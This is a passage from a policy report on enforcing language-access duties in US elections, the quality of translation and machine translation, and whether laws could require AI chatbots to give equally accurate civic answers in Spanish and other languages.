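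The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Union County* shows that the department filed observer reports from 28 polling places after the November 2023 election and from another 28 after the June 2024 primary. It also filed a notice in December 2024, possibly with reports from that November's election. From then until July 2026, the docket records only changes of lawyers. The decree requires the department to send the reports to the county's lawyers but not to file them in court, so observers may have kept coming, though the public would be less likely to find out.

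The decree expires on December 31, 2026, unless the department shows good cause to extend it. The parties chose that date so observers could monitor the 2024 and 2026 federal elections. After the decree expires, Section 203 will still require Spanish ballots and assistance in Union County, but the county will no longer have to employ coordinators, consult the advisory group or report to the department.

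### A county that fought and a county that offered more

The case against Berks County, Pennsylvania, is the only one on the department's list in which a court ruled against a county instead of approving a settlement. The department sued in 2003 over the treatment of Hispanic voters, most of them Puerto Rican. Poll workers had been hostile to these voters, given them too little help in Spanish and turned away the people they brought to assist them. The court granted a preliminary injunction in March and permanent relief in August. The department then sent observers to check that the county complied.

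The court in Berks relied on the right of people schooled in Puerto Rico to vote without knowing English, the right to a helper and Section 2's general ban on discrimination, and found no violation of Section 203. The department's 2005 case against Boston also involved Section 2. As Demos recounts, the department alleged that officials had treated Latino and Asian American voters disrespectfully and had improperly influenced or ignored their choices on the ballot. In cases like these, poor language help is part of a wider pattern of mistreatment, which makes discrimination easier to prove. A chatbot that answers politely in Spanish but omits the witness rule would not produce evidence of such a pattern.

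In 2004, San Diego County settled the department's complaint about Spanish-speaking and Filipino voters and also agreed to provide a full Vietnamese program. The county's Vietnamese community had narrowly missed the threshold for coverage under Section 203, so the department could not have won that program in court under that section. Adding a third language is easier when a county is already reorganizing its translation and recruitment, and an AI provider already building tests for several languages might accept an extra one in a settlement for the same reason.

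### Whether election offices comply

Lawsuits show how the department dealt with the places it chose to sue, but they provide little evidence about the other covered jurisdictions, which now number more than 300.

The best-known survey suggests that many offices fell well short. Before Congress renewed the act in 2006, the political scientists Michael Jones-Correa and Israel Waismel-Manor checked covered counties and found that only about two-thirds had voter registration materials in the required language. These materials are among the easiest to provide, since an office can translate a form once and reuse it for years.

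*Bilingual Voting Assistance*, a 2008 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined 14 election offices. The offices provided a wide range of help, but officials had trouble recruiting enough bilingual poll workers and knowing where to send them. Few offices had formally evaluated whether voters found the help useful. Because GAO selected the jurisdictions and relied on what their officials reported, the findings are better evidence of practical difficulties than of how common compliance was.

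A court order does not guarantee compliance either. Section 203 had covered Pawtucket, Rhode Island, for Spanish since 2011, according to the Justice Department (2024), which sued the city in May 2024. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. City of Pawtucket* describes a five-year decree, much like Union County's, that a court approved in July. Six weeks later, at the September primary, volunteers from the advocacy group Common Cause found that six of the city's 28 precincts were missing Spanish signs on matters such as voter ID, provisional ballots and the bilingual hotline.

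Officials had fixed most of the problems by mid-afternoon, more than eight hours after the polls opened. The city described the primary as a success. Rhode Island Current reported that the Justice Department was reviewing the complaint and would send observers in November. The volunteers had no official role, and their group had sent them mainly to check access for people with disabilities. They could find the failures because anyone who knows which signs should be posted can see that one is missing.

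### Effects on registration and turnout

It is hard to tell whether language help increases voting, because covered places differ from others in many ways. They have more immigrants and are often large cities. If turnout is lower in covered counties, it may be because many residents are young or recently naturalized, not because Spanish ballots fail to help.

Daniel Hopkins (2011), in *Translating into Votes*, addressed this problem by comparing places just above and just below the coverage threshold. A county at 5.1% and one at 4.9% should be otherwise similar, so any jump in turnout at the threshold is probably due to coverage. Hopkins used a national survey of Latinos and results from California's June 1998 primary. In both, Spanish-language assistance increased turnout among citizens who spoke little English. The California ballot included a measure to end most bilingual education, and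 support for it was markedly lower in heavily Spanish-speaking neighborhoods that had Spanish assistance. Language assistance therefore seems able to affect results as well as turnout. The method works best near the threshold, and the effect could be different in places far above it, such as Los Angeles.

In *Examining the Causal Impact of the Voting Rights Act Language Minority Provisions* (2016), Bernard Fraga and Julie Merseth used individual voter records from 1,465 counties and municipalities. In covered places, they found higher registration among Latinos and higher turnout among Asian Americans. It isn't obvious why the two groups would benefit at different stages. Most voter files don't record ethnicity, so studies like this usually infer it partly from names, with some error.

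Any effect on a whole ethnic group will look small, because most of its members don't need help in another language. In Union County, citizens with LEP make up about a third of Hispanic voting-age citizens. Suppose that Spanish materials raised turnout among them by 5 points and made no difference to anyone else. Turnout among all Hispanic citizens would then rise by

5 × (27,850 ÷ 83,025) ≈ 1.7 points

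If only two-thirds of covered offices provided the materials, the average effect of coverage would drop to about 1.1 points, which is easy to miss in a survey. Voters who needed and received the materials would still have gained 5 points.

Enforcement may matter as much as coverage. In *Voting Rights for Whom?*, Marschall and Rutherford studied Latino membership of school boards in 1,661 districts between 1984 and 2012. They found that the language provisions increased Latino membership. The size of the effect depended on how long and how consistently a district had been covered, and on whether federal observers had been present. The link with observers is suggestive, but the Justice Department chooses where to send them, so the districts they visited may have differed in other ways.

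Harrison and Gamino (2025), in *Re‐righting the law*, compared how turnout changed among language minorities and other residents, both in counties that the 1975 amendments to the Voting Rights Act protected and in counties that they did not. Turnout among language minorities held steady in the protected counties and declined elsewhere. But they attribute most of the differences they found to preclearance, which required certain places to get federal approval before changing their voting rules, until the Supreme Court disabled it in 2013. The study is therefore stronger evidence for federal oversight than for translated ballots.

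Fifty years after Congress passed the language provisions, Barreto and Casillas (2025) still called their measurable effects "understudied". Existing studies compare places with and without a duty to help. They don't test whether voters do better with a complete translation than with one that omits a step. They support giving people civic information in their own language, but they can't show how much turnout would improve if a chatbot's Spanish score rose from 55% to 71%.

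### Complaints, agreements and commissioners

Under Title VI, enforcement of the public-services duty normally begins when someone complains to the federal agency that funds the service. The agency investigates and, if it finds a violation, must first try to persuade the recipient to comply voluntarily. Most successful cases therefore end in an agreement. In 2014, for example, Rhode Island's courts resolved a federal investigation by agreeing to provide free interpreters.

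If persuasion fails, the agency can ask the Justice Department to sue or can cut off the money, but only after a hearing and a report to Congress. Agencies rarely cut off funds because the step is so drastic. A housing authority that lost its grant for failing Somali tenants would have less money to house them. The threat has also weakened since the department dropped its disparate-impact rules.

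Canada assigns enforcement to a Commissioner of Official Languages, who is independent of the government and reports to Parliament. A French speaker who gets poor service can complain without hiring a lawyer. For decades the commissioner could only investigate and recommend. The complainant could then go to the Federal Court, which is how the *DesRochers* case began. A 2023 law gave the commissioner power to make binding compliance agreements and issue orders, and provided for penalties against some transport companies that serve travelers.

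The Welsh Language Commissioner can investigate a suspected breach of the standards with or without a complaint. The commissioner can then order a public body to take specific steps, require an action plan, publicize the failure or impose a penalty of up to £5,000. The body can appeal to a tribunal. A £5,000 fine would probably be too small to change Google's behavior, but an order to fix its Welsh answers by a certain date might.

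Complaints work best when people know they received worse service. A French speaker in Ottawa notices when the clerk answers in English, but a Spanish speaker usually doesn't notice when a chatbot's fluent answer is incomplete. A commissioner for AI providers would therefore need the power to investigate without waiting for a complaint, as the Welsh commissioner can.

### Who can enforce the duties now

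The Civil Rights Division changed direction within days of President Trump's return to office. Just Security's *What Just Happened* describes a reported order on January 22, 2025, to freeze new civil rights cases, including settlements the division had already approved internally. By May, all but three career attorneys had left the division's Voting Section. A new mission statement focused on fraud and illegal voting and did not mention racial discrimination.

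The prominent cases the department dropped concerned registration, voting restrictions and district maps, not bilingual ballots. The decrees in Union County and Pawtucket remained in force. The Pawtucket docket lists new notices in November and December 2025, but their labels don't show what they were. The loss of staff still affects language cases because the same section supervises decrees and investigates new violations.

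The Justice Department's *DOJ To Monitor Elections in All 50 States for First Time* (2026) announced about 1,000 monitors and observers for the November 3 midterm elections, more than ever before. They were to check compliance with federal voting laws, including the Voting Rights Act. But Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon described the effort in terms of election integrity and transparency, and the announcement did not mention language assistance. Although monitors could have noted a missing Spanish ballot, no such findings seem to have emerged so far.

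A Homeland Security email from December 2025, which became public through a lawsuit in September 2026, may make election offices uneasy about offering help in other languages. *Email shows Trump administration eyed non-English ballots in Georgia* (Groves, 2026) reports that the email referred to a checklist for prosecuting voting crimes and came with a list of places that require or offer election materials in other languages. The list included Gwinnett County, where federal law requires Spanish ballots, and Cobb and DeKalb counties, which provide sample ballots in Spanish and Korean.

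The email was heavily redacted, and Parks, Joffe-Block and Bustillo (2026) say in *A DHS email raises new questions about the Trump administration's election plans* that it is unclear why officials shared the list. A department spokesperson told Groves that immigration agents had no plans to target polling places. The email doesn't prove otherwise, but a county that is free to stop offering Korean sample ballots now has a reason to wonder whether offering them attracts immigration agents' attention.

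Voters and advocacy groups have traditionally sued when the federal government does not. The Justice Department (2022) told a court that it had held for decades that private parties can enforce the act. But the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, ruled in 2023 that private parties cannot sue under Section 2, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in the Rights of Private Individuals to Enforce Section 2* (2024) explains. In July 2025 the Eighth Circuit (2025) extended this to Section 208, which gives voters the right to a helper, because it found nothing in the section's text or structure that lets individuals sue.

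Arkansas United, a group that provides Spanish interpreters at polling places, brought the Section 208 case. Arkansas forbids anyone except a poll worker to help more than six voters. A trial judge held in 2022 that this limit violates Section 208, but the Eighth Circuit decided that the group had no right to sue. In May 2026, the Supreme Court returned two Section 2 cases, from Mississippi and North Dakota, to the lower courts without settling whether private parties can sue. A month later, it left the Arkansas decision in place. Wang reported that, as of June, no other federal appeals court had adopted the Eighth Circuit's view.

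Neither ruling decided who can enforce Section 203, but the same reasoning could apply to it because the act's provision on lawsuits over Section 203 mentions only the Attorney General. If courts accepted that argument, only the Justice Department, which has other priorities, could bring a federal lawsuit against covered counties in those seven states over their ballots.

Our Minneapolis voter is in one of the seven states, so if a poll worker refused to let her daughter translate, she could complain to the Justice Department but could not sue under Section 208. She may have a claim under Minnesota's 2024 voting rights act, which gives individuals the right to sue. *The Supreme Court has left limited alternatives for protecting minority voting rights* (Wang, 2026) lists such state laws among the few remaining ways to protect minority voters, but many states have no such law.

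### What an AI duty could borrow

Volunteers could check Pawtucket's signs because the signs hang in public and stay the same all day. A chatbot's answers are private and vary between users, so outsiders can find failures only by asking it many questions. A legislature could make failures easier to see by requiring providers to publish a standard set of civic questions, the reference answers and their chatbots' scores in each language. The law would also have to let outsiders repeat the test on the consumer version of the chatbot. Some questions should stay secret, or providers might correct only the answers to the published ones.

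Union County's coordinators are a model for an inexpensive addition, a named official for each language with the authority to get an answer corrected before an election. Without one, a voter group that finds an error in a chatbot's Somali answers has little idea whom to tell, and the employee who reads the message may not understand Somali. An advisory group of speakers could help by pointing out which omissions confuse people, and the provider could be required to explain in writing why it rejected their advice.

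Federal observers watch the service voters receive, while the county itself reports on staffing and complaints. An AI duty would need both kinds of check. A provider could report the languages it tested, its scores and its corrections, and independent testers could check the answers users get. The report would have to arrive early enough for the provider to fix a serious error, just as Union County's staffing list arrives 30 days before an election. A provider that replaced its model after submitting the report would have to repeat the tests.

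An expiry date makes an agreement easier to accept, but a date alone is a poor way to decide when supervision should end. Union County's decree will end after a fixed period, whatever the last observers find. For an AI provider, whose model may change several times between elections, it would make more sense to end supervision once the provider has passed the tests in two consecutive election cycles.

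The 11-year gap in lawsuits is the best argument against relying on a single government office to enforce such a duty. An independent commissioner would be less exposed to changes of administration, and a clear right to sue would let users enforce the duty themselves if the commissioner did nothing. A legislature that wants private lawsuits should say so in the statute, since Congress's failure to do that in Section 208 allowed the Eighth Circuit to rule them out.

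## Standards for translation quality and the dispute over machine translation

Anyone who enforces a language duty has to decide whether a particular text is good enough. US election law offers little more than three adjectives as a standard. Professional translators have more exact methods, including a formula for scoring errors, but developed them for documents that somebody can read before publication.

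### What the election guidelines ask for

The Justice Department first issued guidelines on the Voting Rights Act's language provisions in 1976. The current text, eCFR's *Implementation of the Provisions of the Voting Rights Act*, requires material in a minority language to be "clear, complete and accurate". To judge whether a county has met this standard, the Attorney General considers, among other things, whether it consulted members of the language group about the translation. The guidelines do not require a certified translator or set a maximum error rate.

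Asking about consultation makes sense because an official who can't read Vietnamese cannot judge a Vietnamese ballot, but a county can consult a community group and still print a mistake. Under another part of the guidelines, compliance is "best measured by results," and a county may choose a cheaper method if it works as well as the expensive one. A county could therefore use machine translation as long as voters ended up equally well informed, but the guidelines include no way to measure how well informed voters are.

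### Errors that reached voters

In November 2000, ballots at six polling sites in Flushing, Queens, had the Chinese words for "Democratic" and "Republican" swapped in every state race. Some Chinese-speaking voters may have chosen the wrong candidates as a result, according to The Village Voice's *Chinatown Ballot Shows ‘Republican’ as ‘Democrat’*, though the head of an Asian American legal group doubted that this changed the outcome. New York's elections board relied on outside translation companies. Employees who knew some Chinese looked at the ballots, but nobody was assigned to proofread them.

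In 2012, the Chinese instructions on the mail ballot in Arcadia, California, mistakenly allowed three votes for city council, while the English, Spanish and Vietnamese instructions allowed two. If a voter followed the Chinese instructions and chose three candidates, none of her council votes would count. The Los Angeles Times' *Arcadia officials grapple with Chinese language ballot error* (2012) reports that state-approved translators had translated the ballot and that a Chinese-speaking voter found the error. The city published notices in local papers and offered replacement ballots.

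In 2012, Maricopa County, Arizona, told some Spanish readers that the presidential election was on November 8 instead of November 6. The error appeared on about 30 voter cards and 2,000 bookmarks, according to KPBS (2012), and the county had to run a Spanish-language campaign to correct it.

The wrong date appeared again in August 2026, when thousands of sample ballots for the August 18 election in Monroe County, Florida, listed election day in Spanish as November 5, 2024. The county's elections supervisor told the local paper that she had pointed out the error to the printer seven weeks earlier and that three Spanish speakers in her office had checked the final proof. Keys Weekly's *Sample ballots show wrong election date in Spanish* (2026) shows her marked-up copy. But the printer used the wrong version. The official ballots had the right date.

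Officials did not blame translation software in any of these cases, so the fair comparison for machine translation is the human translation that counties actually produce, including its mistakes. Each error was only a number, a date or a pair of swapped words in a text that may otherwise have been good Spanish or Chinese, so it is hard to catch with any method that judges a text as a whole.

### How translators check a text

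The usual safeguard is to control who translates. *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557*, a December 2024 letter from the Office for Civil Rights at the federal health department (HHS), explains what makes a translator "qualified" under the health-care rules. The translator must have shown that they can write and understand both languages, be able to translate accurately and completely, and follow professional ethics. An employee who merely describes himself as bilingual does not qualify.

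ISO 17100, a 2015 international standard for translation companies, requires one qualified translator to produce the text and a second person to compare all of it with the original. It doesn't cover post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine's draft. A separate standard, ISO 18587 of 2017, requires the post-editor to have a translator's skills and to bring the draft up to the level of a human translation. A light cleanup that leaves the text merely understandable is not enough. Both standards govern how a company works, so a certificate makes a correct notice more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

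An official who doesn't read the language can ask for a back-translation, in which another person or program translates the text back into English. *Making sure the translation is right*, by the nonprofit Center for Civic Design, gives the example of a machine that translated "polling place" as "colegio electoral", which came back as "Electoral College". The phrase does mean a polling place in Spain, but it could confuse a voter in Phoenix. Back-translation can also miss errors, because a program may reverse its own mistake and turn a clumsy word-for-word translation back into perfect English.

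Community review catches problems that a second translator or a back-translation is likely to miss. When the center tested election material with Vietnamese speakers, some objected to "đăng kí", an accurate word for registration, because they associated it with forced registration for reeducation camps after the Vietnam War. They preferred "ghi danh". Both words would translate back into English as "registration".

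Reviewers also need a shared vocabulary. A translator who assessed the Spanish election information in Gwinnett County, Georgia, for Atlanta Civic Circle (2024) found that terms for the same thing varied from place to place. The usual remedy is a glossary. Under a recommendation for the November 2026 election, published by the California Secretary of State, the state would finish a common glossary by early August and keep having county language specialists check outside translators' work. One reason is that an error found late can delay the printing of ballots.

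Checking translations is slow. One election office told the Center for Civic Design that it sometimes has to translate up to 140,000 words, in 700 documents, in under three weeks. At a typical 2,500 words a day, that would take one translator 56 days, before any review. The office expects to rewrite 25% to 30% of what an outside company delivers. When it can't proofread everything, it tries to check at least a quarter of the documents.

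### Scoring errors with MQM

Translators who need a number often use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a system for counting errors and weighting them by type and severity. It began as an EU-funded project, and Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, describe the current version. An evaluator marks each error in the text and gives it a type, such as accuracy or style, and one of four severity levels. The default weights are:

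- Neutral, 0: a matter of preference, or not the translator's fault
- Minor, 1: limited effect on how well the text works
- Major, 5: a serious effect on whether readers can understand, trust or use the text
- Critical, 25: the whole text is unfit for its purpose, or could cause serious physical, financial or reputational harm

The score is then

1 − (total penalty points ÷ number of words)

where each error's penalty is its severity weight multiplied by a weight for its type. The type weights are often all 1, but an agency could give errors of accuracy more weight than errors of style.

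Suppose two translators each translate a county's 500-word notice about mail voting into Spanish. One leaves ten slightly awkward phrases, while the other writes flawless Spanish but gets the ballot deadline wrong.

| Text | Error | Penalty points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500-word notice | Ten minor errors | 10 | 0.98 |
| 500-word notice | One wrong deadline, counted as major | 5 | 0.99 |
| 500-word notice | One wrong deadline, counted as critical | 25 | 0.95 |
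| 5,000-word voter guide | One wrong deadline, counted as critical | 25 | 0.995 |

If the deadline error counts as major, the notice that could keep people from voting scores higher than the awkward one. With a pass mark of 0.99, which Lommel and colleagues use as an example, it would pass and the awkward notice would fail. If the error counts as critical, the order reverses and the notice with the deadline error fails clearly.

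The higher weight doesn't solve the problem in a long document. In a 5,000-word voter guide, the same critical error lowers the score by only half a point out of 100, because the formula divides the penalty by the word count. The guide would pass even at 0.995, the stricter threshold that Lommel and colleagues suggest a buyer of legal translations might choose. But the accuracy of the rest of the guide doesn't help a voter who relies on the line with the error.

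Many organizations fail any text that contains even one critical error, whatever its score. Others use steeper weights. The European Parliament's *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024) deducts 50 points for a minor error, 150 for a major one and 1,500 for a critical one, so a critical error counts ten times as much as a major one, compared with five times under the MQM defaults. For civic information, automatic failure is probably the better rule, since under any set of weights a long enough text can pass despite a critical error.

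Because a critical error means automatic failure, the choice between major and critical can decide whether a translation fails, and trained evaluators often disagree about severity. An evaluator could call a wrong ballot deadline major because it causes no physical, financial or reputational harm in the ordinary sense, or critical because it makes a notice about the deadline unfit for its purpose. An election office or a regulator could settle most such arguments in advance by listing the errors that always count as critical, such as those in dates, deadlines, eligibility rules, party names and the number of candidates a voter may choose. All four documented ballot errors would then cause automatic failure.

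### Whether a person has to check the machine

The clearest American rule on machine translation is the health-care rule that implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Under eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a qualified human translator has to review a machine translation if any of three things is true:

- the text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access
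- accuracy is essential
- the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language

The health department's 2024 letter allows a paramedic who has no interpreter to use translation software immediately in an emergency, provided a qualified translator checks the result as soon as practicable. For texts that do not need review, it advises warning patients that the translation may contain errors.

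IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026) reports that a federal court has struck down gender identity provisions in the 2024 health rule. But the requirement for human review was still in the regulations on July 20, 2026. If the same rule applied to elections, mail ballot instructions would need review on all three grounds.

Voting rights groups have asked election offices for similar or stricter standards. In October 2022, ACLU of Northern California's *Letter Regarding Section 203* (2022) urged Colusa County not to use Google Translate for election materials, including the widget that translates whole websites. The ACLU of Texas reviewed county websites and found that 36 of the 88 Texas counties covered by the language provisions did not provide adequate Spanish materials. Several had relied heavily on machine translation, but others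 had translated nothing, so the figure does not measure how often software fails. An advocate for Asian American voters told the Center for Public Integrity about a site that had mistranslated "primary election" as an election about elementary school.

Most of these complaints concern software that is several years old. Isabelle Muhlbauer of the civil rights group LatinoJustice told Atlanta Civic Circle that software typically translates word for word, but current language models take the surrounding passage into account and would be unlikely to confuse a primary election with a primary school. The medical evidence is also dated. When the health department proposed its rule, Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* cited a 2021 study of Google Translate in emergency rooms as a sign that the technology was not ready for some medical uses.

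There is still a case for reviewing translations as software improves, because fluent mistakes are harder to notice. The Center for Civic Design compares a bad translation to a spam email, whose odd wording puts the reader on guard. A language model that gets a deadline wrong in Spanish will usually still write fluently, so the reader gets no such warning.

The case for speed starts from what people get without machine translation, which is often nothing. Suppose that a correct notice does a reader one unit of good, a wrong one does k units of harm, and a share p of the machine-translated notices is wrong. Publishing them without review is better than publishing nothing if

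1 − p > k × p

which is the same as p < 1 ÷ (1 + k). For an invitation to an open house at the election office, a mistake is a nuisance. If k is 1, machine translation is worthwhile as long as more than half of the notices are right. For a ballot deadline, k might be 20, and then fewer than about one notice in 21 can be wrong. The harm is greater partly because a voter with no Spanish notice may still telephone the office or ask her daughter, whereas one with a wrong notice thinks she already knows.

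This supports the health rule's approach of requiring review only where a mistake would be serious, and it is also a reason not to insist on perfect review when time is short. A flawless Spanish notice is useless if it arrives after the deadline. A county that learns on the Monday before an election that a polling place has changed should probably publish a machine translation at once and have somebody check it within the hour. The two camps mostly disagree about texts that nobody will check. Attorney General Bondi's July 2025 memo leaves room for such unchecked translations, because it encouraged federal agencies to use machine translation and did not mention human review.

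### How election offices use language models

In Doña Ana County, in southern New Mexico, the nonprofit U.S. Digital Response spent about 12 weeks helping election staff build a Spanish–English glossary and a translation assistant that runs on an OpenAI GPT model. According to the nonprofit's *Building a bilingual foundation for elections*, professional translators had taken three days to a few weeks per job, so the county translated only about half of its election materials, mostly the ones the law requires. With the assistant, the county translates about 90%, including flyers, videos and social media posts.

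The assistant writes a first draft and suggests other phrasings. It translates high-stakes passages back into English for review, and flags terms that have no Spanish equivalent or are missing from the glossary. Bilingual employees then decide what to publish. The work also improved the English originals, because plainer English is easier to translate.

The nonprofit reported these results itself, and they measure how much the county translates, not how accurately. The project created quality-scoring guides, but the published account includes no scores. One employee calls the tool more trustworthy than Google Translate and adds that she has picked up some Spanish along the way, so her confidence is better evidence of the tool's convenience than of its accuracy. The county's process would also fall short of the health rule unless the employees who review the drafts had demonstrated a translator's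 skills. Still, a small mistake would do little harm in most of the added material, and Spanish speakers previously got none of it.

Doña Ana's results may not carry over to the languages that models handle less well. Election offices also have the fewest reviewers in many of these languages, so they may have the most trouble checking the drafts that most need it.

Official advice permits these tools but leaves the responsibility with staff. *AI in Action*, published in March 2026 by the U.S. Election Assistance Commission, the federal agency that advises election offices, gives examples of offices using AI to schedule poll workers, draft social media posts and write up meetings, but none involves translation. The guide warns that AI can perform differently across languages, and it tells offices to have a person review every output and always verify dates and deadlines. It also suggests comparing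 the output of several tools, which is an easy way to find some errors, although two models that learned the same outdated rule will give the same wrong answer.

Matt Masterson and Ethan Chumley of Microsoft gave state officials similar advice in August 2025. Their presentation, *AI for Elections Accelerator* (Masterson and Chumley 2025), lists translation among the suitable uses of AI in election offices. They advise against using AI where it is difficult for people to confirm the result or intervene. An official has time to check and correct a translated leaflet, but usually not a chatbot's answer.

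### Why a chatbot's answer is harder to judge

MQM cannot measure a chatbot's accuracy directly because an answer has no original to compare it with. In MQM, "accuracy" means that a translation matches its source, whether or not the source is true. If a chatbot gave the old witness rule to our Minneapolis voter in Spanish and to another voter in English, an evaluator who treated the English answer as the source would find no error. Hennepin County's outdated Spanish checklist could likewise be a perfect translation of an English one.

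An evaluator can avoid this problem by grading against a reference answer, as de la Fuente and colleagues did. A missing witness requirement then counts as an omission, and a wrong deadline as a critical error. Writing a reference answer takes much more work than using the English version of a leaflet. One purpose of W3C's *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group* is to update the framework for generative AI.

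Approval also guarantees less for a chatbot than for a leaflet. If the printer uses the right file, every copy of a leaflet matches the version the translator approved. A chatbot's answers vary, so a correct answer now does not guarantee a correct one later. It is better to test a sample of answers, as a factory tests a sample of its products. Lommel and colleagues recommend this approach, called statistical quality control, for translation samples of less than about a page. It estimates the risk of rejecting a good batch and the risk of accepting a bad one.

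Unless a regulator tests a large sample, it runs a high risk of missing critical errors. If it checks 300 randomly chosen Spanish answers and finds no critical errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, because at that rate a sample of 300 would contain none about 5% of the time. If 100,000 Spanish-speaking voters each asked one question, a 1% rate would mean about 1,000 of them received an answer with a critical error. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, the regulator would need about 3,000 answers with no critical errors.

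A rule like the one for health care would be hard to apply to a live conversation, because no qualified translator can review each answer before the voter reads it. It also isn't clear that such an answer counts as machine translation. Baker's *Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act and Language Access* quotes the federal definition, which covers automated, text-based translation "between various languages". A chatbot that composes its answer directly in Spanish may not be translating anything. A hospital that used one to give patients language assistance might therefore escape the specific requirement for human review, though the regulation would still require the assistance to be accurate, as it does for all language assistance.

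People can still check the material a chatbot draws on, such as official pages and glossaries, and grade samples of its answers afterwards. Correcting a mistake is harder than with a printed ballot. Arcadia knew which ballot contained the wrong instruction and could send postcards to the voters who had received it. A provider that discovered a wrong deadline in its Somali answers would have to search past conversations to learn whom it had misinformed, and might have no way to reach people who had asked without an account.

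## Which laws could bind a private AI provider

No American law appears to require an AI provider to answer questions about voting or benefits as accurately in Spanish as in English. Most related laws bind parties other than AI providers or require something other than accuracy. The European Union has come closest to a duty that covers both language and the accuracy of election answers, and ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply.

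### Why the existing duties stop short of the provider

Section 203 binds state and local governments, and Title VI binds recipients of federal financial assistance. An AI provider is normally neither. Selling chatbot subscriptions to federal agencies doesn't change this, because payment for a product isn't financial assistance.

The Constitution doesn't require private AI providers to give language minorities equally accurate civic information. The Fourteenth Amendment guarantees equal protection of the laws, but it restricts states. Since 1883, the Supreme Court has held that it does not apply to purely private conduct. This rule, called the state action doctrine, has a few exceptions, including one for running elections. In *Terry v. Adams* (1953), a private club of white voters in a Texas county held its own vote before the Democratic primary, and its winners nearly always took office.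 The Court treated the club's vote as part of the public election.

It would probably fail to argue that a chatbot has taken over part of the same job by telling millions of people how to vote. The exception covers only functions that governments have traditionally performed exclusively, and newspapers, parties and civic groups have always explained voting rules too. In 2019 the Supreme Court refused to treat the private operator of Manhattan's public access television channels as a state actor, and a federal appeals court reached the same result for YouTube in 2020. Even if a provider counted as a state actor, it would violate equal protection only if it discriminated on purpose, and nobody has suggested that the Spanish gap is deliberate.

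Title II of the federal Civil Rights Act forbids some private businesses, such as hotels, restaurants and theaters, to discriminate by national origin. It does not mention language.

### Public bodies that deploy a chatbot

A public body keeps its language duties when it puts a chatbot on its website. If a county covered for Vietnamese offers voters an English chatbot, Section 203 would presumably require the same help in Vietnamese, because the chatbot's answers are election information. The county can't transfer this duty to its supplier, but it can require the supplier by contract to help meet it.

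New York City's experience shows why the contract matters. In 2023 the city launched the MyCity chatbot, which ran on Microsoft's Azure AI system, to answer business owners' questions about local rules. According to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC’s Troubled Chatbot*, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY found in 2024 that the chatbot advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with federal housing vouchers and told business owners they could take their workers' tips, both of which are illegal.

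The chatbot stayed online until 2026. That January, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, cited it as an example of waste while explaining a $12 billion budget gap and called it "functionally unusable", according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026). He put the cost at about half a million dollars, but The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026) reports that building the foundations alone cost nearly $600,000.

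The answers reporters published were in English, so the case offers no evidence about an accuracy gap between languages. It shows that a city can pay for a chatbot, learn that it gives illegal advice and still leave it running. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* found that the city had poorly managed the wider MyCity project, on which it had spent $100 million, including its oversight of contracts. A language clause would have had little effect unless someone checked compliance.

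A better contract would name the languages, set an accuracy floor for each, and let the city withhold payment until the chatbot met every floor. The supplier would also have to give notice before changing the underlying model, because the old scores would no longer apply. President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" is a federal precedent for buying AI on such terms. It tells agencies to buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully, though it sets no separate standard for languages other than English.

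New York is big enough to bargain over these terms. A rural county that rents a chatbot from a software reseller probably has to accept the standard contract, unless several counties buy together. The contract also covers only the chatbot that the agency buys, so it would not improve the answers our Minneapolis voter gets from ChatGPT on her phone.

People who rely on a government agency's chatbot also have weak rights against the agency. In The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), the city commissioner responsible for the tool mentions Air Canada, which a Canadian tribunal had ordered to pay a customer whom its chatbot misinformed about bereavement refunds, and insists, "That can't happen to government." He had a point, because American courts rarely hold a government to its own bad advice. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a Navy office gave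 a retired welder an outdated rule about how much he could earn. He relied on it and lost six months of disability payments, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not recover them.

### What a company advertises

Consumer protection law binds private companies directly. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices, meaning those likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. When a company aims a claim at a particular group, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. A Spanish-language advertisement promising reliable answers about voting would have to be true for people who ask in Spanish.

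The FTC's 2025 case against Workado suggests how this could work. Workado advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that it scored only 53% on general text because its model was trained on academic writing. The settlement requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any accuracy claim. A provider that promised Spanish answers "as accurate as English" based on exam questions would be making much the same mistake. Anthropic's published scores for Spanish are safer because the company names the exam they come from.

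Most language claims are vaguer than that. A company that says its chatbot "supports" 50 languages may have promised little more than that it will reply in them.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a broader theory. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the commission argues that AI companies have spent years presenting their products as giving the best answer they can. Secretly steering a model away from a correct answer could therefore deceive users. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the FTC's earlier AI work mostly concerned exaggerated claims about what a product could do.

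According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the proposed statement concerns intentional steering. It would do little for Spanish speakers, because an accuracy gap that nobody planned falls outside it. But it would be a good defense against leveling down, since a provider that secretly weakened its English answers would be doing what the FTC describes.

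A company can also avoid a deception claim by being honest. In the summary of its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC accepts that truthful statements about a model's aims may prevent deception. A notice in Spanish that voting answers are less complete in Spanish would help the Minneapolis voter, but she would still have to learn about the witness elsewhere.

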